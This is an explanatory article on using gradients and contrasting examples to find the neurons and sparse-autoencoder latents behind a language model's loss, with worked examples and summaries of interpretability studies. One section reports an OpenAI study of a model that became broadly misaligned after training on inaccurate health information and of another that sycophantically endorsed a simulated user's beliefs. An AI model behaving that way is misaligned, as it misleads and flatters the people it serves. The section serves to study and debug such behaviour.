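# Locating the neurons responsible for a language model's loss with gradients and contrasting examples

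## What a loss gradient says about a neuron

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. It contains billions of learned numbers, and engineers don't decide in advance which of them will handle grammar, arithmetic or a memorised passage, so researchers have to search the trained model to find out. One way to search is to compute gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's error, or loss, would change if a single quantity inside the network changed slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure engineers use to train these models, computes the gradient for every such quantity in one backward pass, so a researcher can score millions of candidates with little more computation than it takes to run the model.

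A model's loss on a single text has many causes, so researchers usually compute gradients on contrasting examples, such as a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one, or a passage that the model recites from memory and one that it does not. The resulting scores, one for each part of the network, form a gradient map. The map's usefulness depends on whether it can find the parts of the network responsible for the loss, and on how much of the model's computation it misses.

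### Next-token prediction and the loss

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start from the rule that the probability of a whole text is a product, in which each token has a probability given all the tokens before it. At each position the network produces a logit, i.e., an unnormalised score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability p(t) that the model gave to the token t that actually came next:

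L = −log p(t)

A probability of 0.98 for the right token gives a loss of 0.02, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss on a passage is the average over its tokens. It depends only on the probabilities the model gave the right tokens, so a model that chose the right verb by tracking the subject can have the same loss as one that guessed from the nearest noun.

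### Where a neuron sits

A language model has a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has two parts that take this vector as input and add their output to it. The attention part consists of several heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by another matrix, the down-projection, to return to the size of the residual stream.

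A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer between those two matrices, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Neuron u has a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out. Its activation n and the output of the MLP are:

n_u = g(x · w_in,u)

MLP(x) = Σ_u n_u w_out,u

The input weights therefore fix the pattern the neuron responds to, and the output weights fix what it adds to the residual stream when it responds. In the gated MLPs of Llama and similar models, the activation is a product of two projections of x, but it still sits directly before the down-projection. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, take their neurons from this point. This is a good choice because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which makes a single coordinate more likely to mean something on its own.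 Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use "neuron" more broadly, for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it. The wider term "unit" covers whatever a researcher chooses to score, including attention heads, single weights and the latents of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features).

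### The gradient of an activation and the gradient of a weight

Activations change with every text and every token position, whereas weights stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Each has its own gradient.

The activation gradient, ∂L/∂n, is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes, with the weights held constant. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and a loss gradient of −0.2, more activation would lower the loss. Setting the neuron to zero changes the activation by −3, so the loss should change by about (−3) × (−0.2) = +0.6. A rise of 0.6 multiplies the probability of the right token by e^−0.6, or about 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 0.50 to about 0.27. This is an estimate because the slope at 3 may not hold all the way down to 0.

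For weights, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, set out the calculation step by step. The backward sweep starts at the logits, where the error signal is simple: p(t) − 1 for the right token and p(k) for every other token k. The chain rule then carries this signal back through the layers. Wherever the model computed an output z = xW from an input x, the gradient of the weight matrix W is the product of that input and the signal δ = ∂L/∂z that arrives at the output. Applied to the input weights of a single neuron, this gives:

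∂L/∂w_in = δ x, where δ = g′(z) ∂L/∂n

If the slope g′(z) is 1 in the worked example, δ is −0.2. An input weight's gradient is δ times its incoming value, so it is −0.4 for an incoming value of 2 and 0 for an incoming value of 0. Training moves weights against their gradients. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step adds 0.004 to the first weight, and the neuron then responds slightly more strongly to the same input. The output weights follow the same rule, with the activation of 3 as their input. Katz and colleagues call the combined effect "imprint and shift", because the step stores a copy of the input in the neuron's input weights and moves its output towards the target token. For a text of many tokens, a weight's gradient is the sum of these products over all positions.

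The two kinds of gradient are also related, since multiplying each output weight by its own gradient and adding the products gives n × ∂L/∂n, here −0.6. This is expected because shrinking all of a neuron's output weights to zero removes its effect, just as setting its activation to zero does.

### Three different questions

A researcher who asks which neuron is "responsible" for a loss may mean the one that could change the loss, the one that did affect it on this example, or the one that training would alter. A silent neuron can fit the first meaning but not the other two. For example, a neuron with a ReLU nonlinearity outputs zero for every negative input. If its input is negative and its activation gradient is −5, raising its activation from 0 to 0.1 would lower the loss by about 0.5. But the neuron contributed nothing on this example, because its activation was already zero. Training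 on the example wouldn't change its weights either. The slope of ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so the gradient of the input weights is zero, and the gradient of the output weights is zero because it is proportional to the activation.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to illustrate the difference between potential and actual effect. Final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, so an extra dollar is better spent on the second. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. The gradient gives the return on an extra dollar, and the gradient multiplied by the amount invested gives the contribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable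 artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that units of measurement help to keep the two apart. In the earlier example, −0.2 is an amount of loss per unit of activation, while 0.6 is an amount of loss.

The estimate can still be wrong after multiplying the gradient by the activation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient times x is also zero, even though the output is due entirely to the input. The integrated gradients score avoids this particular failure by averaging the gradient along the path from 0 to x.

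The distinction matters for model editing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of the prompt, restored internal states from the undisturbed run, and recorded which layers brought the right answer back. They then tried to overwrite the fact by editing one MLP layer at a time. If facts are easiest to change where the model reads them from, edits should work best at the layers that restored the answer. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. This may be partly because edits worked nearly everywhere, with average success above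 96% at every tested layer except the last. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports a similar result for ordinary fine-tuning. It trained each of 160 locations in LLaMA3-8B separately and found that almost any of them could take up a new fact. Changing an answer by editing a location is therefore weak evidence that the answer was stored there.

Predicting what training will change is harder still, since a weight gradient describes only the next step, and every step changes the gradients that follow. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and repeatedly located the important components during training. The set of important components changed substantially, even on a task where the model began with more than 85% accuracy. Attention components shifted much more than MLP components, which is mildly encouraging for work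 on neurons. However, the components in this study were whole weight matrices, and the important neurons within a matrix may change even when the matrix's importance is stable.

### What a contrast adds

To give "is" a high probability after "The teacher", a model has to detect that the text is English, that a verb is likely next, that the present tense fits, and that the subject is singular. The gradient of the loss reflects all of this, so even a perfectly accurate gradient map of the sentence could not show which neurons handle grammatical number.

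Marks and colleagues pair the sentence with "The teachers" and take the gradient of a narrower metric than the loss, log P(are) − log P(is). Anything that makes both verbs more likely by the same amount cancels out of this metric. The score multiplies the gradient by the difference between a neuron's activations on the two sentences, so a neuron that has the same activation on both scores zero.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied such scores to 46 tasks in language, formal, physical and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. A typical pair was an addition problem and the same problem with one number changed. For each task, they replaced the activations of the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons with those from the altered problem while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell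 by 25.9% on average when the other task came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when it came from another. The contrasting examples had evidently helped locate neurons involved in something more specific than general competence, though the experiment shows this for broad domains and not for single behaviours.

Contrasting two examples makes a neuron's score more specific, but the score then misses any computation the examples share. If the neuron from the worked example has an activation of 3 on both sentences, its contrastive score is zero, even though removing it would still raise the loss by about 0.6.

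### Testing whether a unit is responsible

A gradient score is a prediction about an intervention. The direct test is to intervene. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one example x, replaces the activation of unit u with the value it had on the other example x′, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. With m for the metric, the effect is:

effect(u) = m(x with u set to u(x′)) − m(x)

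If the neuron's activation is 3 on x and 1 on x′, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation is −0.2, the predicted effect of the patch on the loss is (1 − 3) × (−0.2) = +0.4. Attribution patching uses this product instead of rerunning the model. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the clean activations were necessary for the behaviour, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they were sufficient to restore it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and the way of corrupting the prompt can change which units appear important.

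Ablation needs no second example. The researcher sets a unit to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and sees how the model behaves without it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues prefer the average in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the unit's usual level. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found a few attention heads that copy the name to the output. When they ablated all of these heads together, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A unit may therefore contribute to the intact model's output even if ablating it has little effect.

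Researchers rarely stop at one unit. A circuit is a subset C of the units in a model M that someone proposes as the cause of a behaviour. Two scores, in the form that Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use, measure how well the proposal holds up:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average metric with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(M∖C) is the average with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is the average with every unit ablated. Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 1. If the circuit scores 3.4 alone and the model scores 1.6 without it, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8 and its completeness is 0.2. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

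Faithfulness and completeness are both needed because each can reveal omissions that the other misses. Suppose a circuit includes only one of two units. If either unit can produce the behaviour unaided, the circuit has perfect faithfulness, but ablating its unit changes nothing, so the completeness test reveals the omission. If the behaviour needs both units, ablating the one in the circuit destroys the behaviour and completeness looks perfect, but the circuit fails the faithfulness test because it can't produce the behaviour when run alone.

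Published figures are not always comparable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) report a circuit of 11 neurons with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, in a small model they built to have few active neurons. They divide one probability by another without subtracting a baseline. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the units outside the circuit suppress the behaviour on balance. For example, in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 attention heads performs better alone than the intact model.

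Wang and colleagues, who introduced completeness as a criterion for circuits, used a harder test, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the removal of any subset of the circuit's units. Their own circuit reached 87% of the model's performance, and it passed when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst subset, they found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so checking them all is infeasible. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the simpler removal test because checking only a small sample of subsets may give unreliable results.

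## Choosing the contrasting examples and the loss

A contrastive score misses whatever the examples share, so researchers need to choose the contrast before computing any gradients. They can compare two prompts, two completions of the same prompt, or two collections of text. They can also compare each activation with zero or with its average, without a second example. The choice of loss matters just as much, because a unit gets a score only if it can affect the loss.

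### What each contrast cancels

When comparing two matched prompts, the choice of the second determines what the map can show. *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language, and replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" changes only the attribute the model has to recall.

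Small changes to the pair can alter the result considerably. In the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, three main heads of GPT-2 small copy the right name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports that replacing the second "John" with "Mary" exposed only one of the three. Replacing the two names in the opening clause with random names, or adding noise to them, exposed all three under almost every variant of the test. Neither result is wrong, because the two kinds of corruption remove different information.

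Two completions of one prompt share everything before the completion begins, so comparing them isolates whatever in the model's processing of the prompt favours one over the other. Two collections of text, such as memorised and non-memorised paragraphs, are easier to assemble because nobody has to match individual texts. But comparing collections cancels only what is equal on average, so a difference in typical topic or vocabulary stays in the map.

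A researcher without a second example needs a baseline to compare each neuron's activation with. If the baseline is zero, a neuron's score covers everything it does for the text, including ordinary grammar. Using the neuron's average activation as the baseline subtracts its usual level. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on this text and an average of 2.9, its score reflects only the difference of 0.1, even if the model depends heavily on the other 2.9.

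Generating the second input automatically, by adding noise to some words or deleting them, may cause the model to process it abnormally. In *Towards Best Practices*, the name-copying heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name in normal prompts. With noise added, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other, whereas swapping the names only exchanged the names' roles. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found a similar problem with missing words. They replaced important words with a mask symbol and gave the sentences to an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b. More than 93% of the altered sentences were less probable to the model than 99% of the originals. When a second model filled the gaps with fluent alternatives, the figure was between 1% and 11%.

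### The contrastive gradient

GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary map of the input words usually gives the highest score to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". This is correct but not very informative, because "from" supports "crying" and "walking" equally well. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore take the gradient of the target word's logit z_t minus the logit z_f of an alternative, which they call the foil:

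g* = ∇(z_t − z_f)

The word "dog" raises the score of "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" raises it when the foil is "walking". Yin and Neubig scored input words, but the same metric works for neurons if we use the derivative ∂(z_t − z_f)/∂n.

The contrastive gradient is also a difference between two loss gradients. The loss for the target is L_t = −z_t + log Σ_k exp(z_k), and the loss for the foil has the same second term, so the sum over the vocabulary disappears from the difference:

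L_f − L_t = z_t − z_f

A neuron that only suppresses some third word therefore scores zero, even though it lowers the ordinary loss by making room for the target.

To test the method, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and wrote rules to mark the word that determines which sentence is correct. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 sentence types and two models, the contrastive maps generally matched the marked words better than the ordinary maps did, and the ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the marked word was further from the prediction. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that agreement with human expectations measures how plausible an explanation is. If a model relied on a shortcut, an accurate map would highlight the shortcut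 instead of the marked word, and so would score badly on this test.

### When two maps can be subtracted

It is often convenient to compute a map for each example and subtract one from the other. Whether the result means anything depends on where the gradients were taken. Let the score of neuron u for completion C be its loss gradient times its distance from a baseline b:

S_u(C) = (∂L_C/∂n_u) (n_u − b_u)

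If n_u and b_u are the same for completions C and C′, the subtraction gives:

S_u(C) − S_u(C′) = (∂(L_C − L_C′)/∂n_u) (n_u − b_u)

This is exactly the map of the subtracted losses. The condition holds on the tokens of a shared prompt because each token in these models receives information only from itself and the tokens to its left, so the completion can't change the prompt's activations. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes this left-to-right rule for the small model Pythia-70M. Once the completions diverge, their tokens have different activations and the equality fails.

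It also fails for two different prompts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and a gradient of −0.2 on one prompt, and an activation of 1 and a gradient of −0.5 on the other. With a baseline of zero its scores are −0.6 and −0.5, a difference of −0.1. Writing g and n for the first prompt and g′ and n′ for the second, the difference splits into two parts:

gn − g′n′ = g(n − n′) + (g − g′)n′

Here the −0.4 part comes from the change in the neuron's activation, and the +0.3 part comes from a change elsewhere in the network that made the loss less sensitive to the neuron. The +0.3 part would be there even if the neuron had the same activation on both prompts. Attribution patching leaves out this part because it takes the gradient on only one prompt. The size of the score then depends on the prompt chosen, since the estimated effect is 0.4 with the first prompt's gradient and 1.0 with the second's.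 Weight gradients don't have this problem, because the weights are the same for every text.

Rescaling the maps before subtracting them also breaks the equality, even on a shared prompt. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do this for integrated gradients, dividing the target's map and the foil's map each by its length. Suppose two units have scores of 3 and 4 for the target, and 3 and 0 for the foil. Plain subtraction gives 0 and 4, so the first unit cancels, as it should. The maps have lengths 5 and 3, so rescaling gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for the first unit and 0.8 for the second. The first unit's negative score wrongly implies that it contributes more to the foil than to the target, when it contributes equally to both.

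### OpenAI's study of misaligned completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used pairs of completions to look for the causes of unwanted behaviour in models at OpenAI. They studied the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. Their autoencoders typically have about two million latents, far too many to test by rerunning the model for each one.

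Each latent i has a direction d_i in the space of the model's activations at a middle layer. The researchers want to know how much a completion's log-loss would rise if the activation a_t at prompt token t returned to its average along that direction. With ā for the average activation over a large set of prompts and g_t for the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to a_t, their estimate is:

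δ_i,t = −(g_t · d_i) ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

A positive score means the latent supports the completion. They average this score over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the score for a completion without the behaviour, and average the result over many pairs. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the subtraction is exact. The score is still only a gradient estimate. It also uses the projection onto d_i instead of the autoencoder's output, so a latent can get a score at a token where the autoencoder would leave it inactive.

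The first model was trained on inaccurate health information and became misaligned much more broadly. The researchers sampled it on prompts that could produce either a misaligned or an aligned answer, which gave them 35 pairs. They then selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. Many of these pointed towards words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and for this model they used 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers.

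To check the selection, they steered the models by strengthening or suppressing one latent at a time while the model wrote. They suppressed latents in the misaligned model to see whether its behaviour improved, and strengthened them in a separate aligned model to see whether its behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the misaligned answers in the first case. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned and aligned models. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer behaviour in either direction, and their average effect was larger.

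The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also steered the aligned models most strongly in the unwanted direction, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It is most active on emotionally charged political commentary, and strengthening it produces aggressive, incendiary text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

These results are good evidence that the method finds latents that influence a behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the gradient is useful, because the two rankings also used different contrasts, one between two completions from a single model and the other between two models. Steering also mainly shows what a latent could do. Suppressing a latent in the misaligned model comes closer to testing whether it was responsible for the behaviour, but strengthening it in another model does not test this. The researchers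 see the provocative latent as a surprising convergence between two different behaviours. However, the unwanted completions in both sets may simply have been more heated in tone, so that the contrast picked out tone along with misalignment.

### Length, position and metric

Matched prompts should have the same number of tokens, because the score subtracts activations position by position. If one landmark takes two tokens and the other takes three, all later tokens are misaligned by one position. *Towards Best Practices* uses token replacements that keep the length equal, partly for this reason.

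Completions of a shared prompt can differ in length, provided the researcher scores neurons only at the prompt's tokens. But summing the loss over a completion's tokens can make a neuron appear to favour the longer completion. Suppose a neuron's gradient is −0.01 for each token of the completion. If one completion has 40 tokens and the other has 10, the gradients of the summed losses are −0.4 and −0.1. Dividing each loss by the number of tokens in its completion makes the two gradients equal.

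The position matters because activations are identical up to the first token at which two prompts differ, so no unit can have a contrastive score before that point. Scoring only the prompt misses any unit that becomes active only while the model is writing the answer. Averaging over all prompt tokens, as the OpenAI study does, reduces noise from individual words, but a latent that matters at one token out of 50 keeps only a fiftieth of its score.

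For a single predicted word, *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the logit difference over the log-loss, which hardly changes once the model is confident in the right token. The gradient of the log-loss with respect to that token's logit is p(t) − 1, which is −0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and −0.02 at 0.98. The logit difference has the same gradient at the output in both cases. An average of log-loss maps therefore gives most weight to examples where the model assigns the right token a low probability.

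Probability is an even worse choice. In one experiment in *Towards Best Practices*, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts. No patch could lower it by more than 0.03, so the test missed a head that makes the right name less likely, while the logit difference detected it. The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately tends to lower its confidence in the wrong answer, which looks like progress towards the right one. Checking the two logits separately reveals this error.

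When a behaviour is only visible over a whole answer, there is no single foil, so the difference between two log-losses replaces the logit difference. The completions should then come from the model itself. Dupre la Tour and Mossing argue that attribution is meant to find what caused an output, and a model did not cause text that someone else wrote. Low-probability tokens also have larger error signals, −0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 compared with −0.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. In text from another source, these low-probability tokens would dominate the map even if they were unrelated to the behaviour.

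### Pairs that differ in more than the behaviour

If one side of a contrast is also longer, angrier or about a different subject, the map will also include units for length, tone or subject. Averaging over many pairs helps only when these differences vary from pair to pair. If every pair has the same flaw, a larger sample makes the wrong units stand out more clearly. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that a single pair of verbs, such as "is" and "are", mixes grammatical number with tense, and that one latent that seemed to mark plurals marked only plural nouns for people, such as "children". Using many verbs and sentences solved these problems.

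*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case. Other researchers had looked for reasoning latents by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text. But the solutions also contain characteristic words, such as "wait" and "let", and in one of the paper's two reasoning datasets they were all about mathematics, whereas the ordinary text came from the web. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents whose activations best separated the two kinds of text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. This was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the latents.

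Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining latents by having another model write text that activated a latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrase real reasoning so that the latent did not activate. None of the 248 passed. This is a strict test, since a latent could contribute to reasoning and still respond to some unrelated text. They also selected latents by activation rather than by gradient. Selecting by gradient would remove latents that have no effect on the loss, but a latent for "wait" may well help the model predict text full of that word, and would then keep a high score.

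Contrasts that researchers elicit with instructions have a similar weakness. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), prompts for a "quantitative" persona surfaced latents for citing statistics, as intended, but also one for safety refusals and borderline harmful content. The paper suggests that unintended shifts in style are one source of this noise. A useful control is to build pairs that differ only in the suspected nuisance, such as two harmless answers, one more heated than the other, and check whether the same units rank highest.

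### Contrasts for realistic errors

Most of these examples are short sentences written for the purpose. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to build contrasts from the mistakes that small Qwen3 models make on standard benchmarks. For each failure, they used four language models and human annotators to look for the first wrong token, then looked for a replacement that would have led the model to a correct response. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1.

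Most failures did not yield a usable pair:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | Lost for lack of a valid replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

In EvalPlus, the researchers lost another 43.3% because they could not identify the first wrong token. The replacement rule was deliberately strict, possibly stricter than necessary. For each of 12 sampled failures, they tried three other plausible replacements, and on average 7.51 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same.

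When there was a pair of tokens to contrast, the maps were often informative. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. Tan and colleagues subtracted the logit of "and" from the comma's logit. The plain gradient of this difference put most weight on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Their preferred method, which computes the gradient through simplified versions of the network's nonlinear steps, put more weight on "not allowed" and "commas". Across 60 failures, they had to mask an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring words to change the model's choice with this method and 3.7 with the plain gradient, so the scoring method matters even when the contrast is good.

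In mathematics, a substantial share of the errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the layers. In one case, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining such errors requires scores for individual neurons, because their analysis added up all the coordinates of each internal vector, but they did not test this. Deciding what counts as an explanation also required judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and on 88% of the coding cases after discussing their definitions.

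Some errors may also have no single wrong token, because they build up over several steps. Comparing whole completions avoids the search for a foil, but it requires both a correct and an incorrect completion from the model, so it only works on prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

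## Computing a score for each neuron

Once researchers have chosen a contrast and a metric, they could measure every neuron's effect by activation patching, but this requires a separate run of the model for each neuron at each token position. Nanda calculates in *Attribution Patching* that patching every attention head in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, while a gradient method needs about as much computation as four runs. Patching each of the model's 307,200 neurons at every position would take about 31 million runs.

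Gradient scores estimate the effects of all neurons together instead of one at a time. Learned masks do too. For example, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a mask to pick out important units. The four commonly used gradient scores are the raw gradient, the gradient times the activation difference, integrated gradients, and relevance patching (RelP). They can rank the same neurons very differently.

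### An example with four neurons

Suppose four neurons, A, B, C and D, determine the metric:

m = 5B + 2C + 6 · min(1, D)

Neuron A has no effect. Neuron D matters only up to an activation of 1, and any activation beyond that changes nothing. A contrast pair consists of an original example x and a counterfactual example x′, with these activations:

| | A | B | C | D | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
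| Original | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The metric falls by 8 from the original to the counterfactual. Patching C alone lowers it by 2, and patching D alone lowers it by 6. Patching A or B doesn't change it, because A has no influence and B has the same activation on both examples. A good score should therefore be 2 for C, 6 for D and 0 for A and B.

The simplest approach is to skip gradients and rank neurons by how much their activations differ. This puts A first, with a difference of 4. Activation is a poor guide in real networks too. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) studied an image classifier's filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern. For each of 100 images, the study ablated the ten most active filters one by one. The correlation between a filter's activation and the effect of ablating it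 was only 0.07.

### The raw gradient

The raw gradient is the slope of the metric at the original example:

s_u = ∂m/∂n_u, evaluated at x

This score takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and it doesn't use the counterfactual. In the example, the gradients of A, B, C and D are 0, 5, 2 and 0. The score correctly rules out A, but it ranks B first, although B has nothing to do with the difference between the two examples. It also misses D, because the metric is flat at D = 3.

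Raw gradients aren't comparable across neurons, because different neurons' activations can be on different scales. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, its activation becomes ten times larger and its gradient ten times smaller. The neuron would drop in a ranking by raw gradient, even though the model's output is the same for every text. Multiplying the gradient by an activation fixes this, because the two factors of 10 cancel.

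### Gradient times activation difference

Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between a neuron's two activations. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means the neuron's activation on the original raised the metric, the score is:

s_u = (n_u(x) − n_u(x′)) ∂m/∂n_u

Computing the scores takes two forward passes, one for each example, and one backward pass. The method assumes that the metric changes linearly as a neuron moves from its value on one example to its value on the other, while the neurons that don't depend on it keep their values.

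Nanda introduced the name for a method he had developed at Anthropic. One advantage is that the scores add up within a layer, so the score of an MLP block is the sum of the scores of its neurons. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because if a signal passes through a neuron in layer 7 and then one in layer 8, both get credit for it and the sum would count it twice. Nanda found that the straight-line assumption works fairly well for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends the method for generating hypotheses. A falsely high score does little harm, because researchers can check the top neurons by patching them, but they may never check a neuron with a falsely low score.

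Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same formula to the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, a method they call edge attribution patching. They compared it with an earlier algorithm that removes connections by actually patching them. Edge attribution patching was better on two of three tasks at recovering circuits that other researchers had found by hand.

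Syed and colleagues also note that the method fails completely when the metric is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the intact model's. This divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative. The intact model is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every unit gets a score of zero. The logit difference doesn't have this problem.

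In the four-neuron example, the gradient at the original gives C the correct score of 1 × 2 = 2, but gives D an incorrect score of 3 × 0 = 0. If we take the gradient at the counterfactual instead, as Nanda does, the slope for D is 6, so its score is 3 × 6 = 18, three times the true effect. The curve is steep up to D = 1 and flat from there to D = 3, so the gradient at the original misses the steep part and the gradient at the counterfactual treats the whole range as steep. Averaging the two scores gives 9, which is still too high. Adding second-order terms at the original would not help, because the metric is flat around D = 3.

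Underestimates like the one for D are a known weakness of attribution patching. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that cause the method to miss important units.

### Integrated gradients

The obvious remedy is to measure the slope at many points between the two activations. Researchers first did this for the inputs of image classifiers. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) describes a photograph that a network classified as a reflex camera with a score of 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out these areas raised the score slightly, to 0.997, so the pixels couldn't have been important. The gradients were misleading because of saturation, the same problem as with neuron D. The researchers also brightened 30 images gradually from black. The network's score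 levelled off long before full brightness for every image, and at about 20% of full brightness for most of them. The gradient at full brightness is therefore measured where the score barely changes.

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight path from the counterfactual to the original. For a neuron u:

s_u = (n_u(x) − n_u(x′)) ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂n_u dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered, so at each α the neuron's activation is n_u(x′) + α(n_u(x) − n_u(x′)). For D, the path runs from 0 to 3. The slope is 6 over the first third and 0 over the rest, so its average is 2, and D's score is 3 × 2 = 6. C has a slope of 2 everywhere and a score of 2, and both scores are correct.

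In practice, researchers estimate the average from N points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. This assumes that N is large enough and that the points along the path are reasonable model states. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the estimate within 5% of the exact value, but it uses 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Researchers studying language models often use far fewer. Marks and colleagues used ten, as did Arora and colleagues in their study of neuron circuits.

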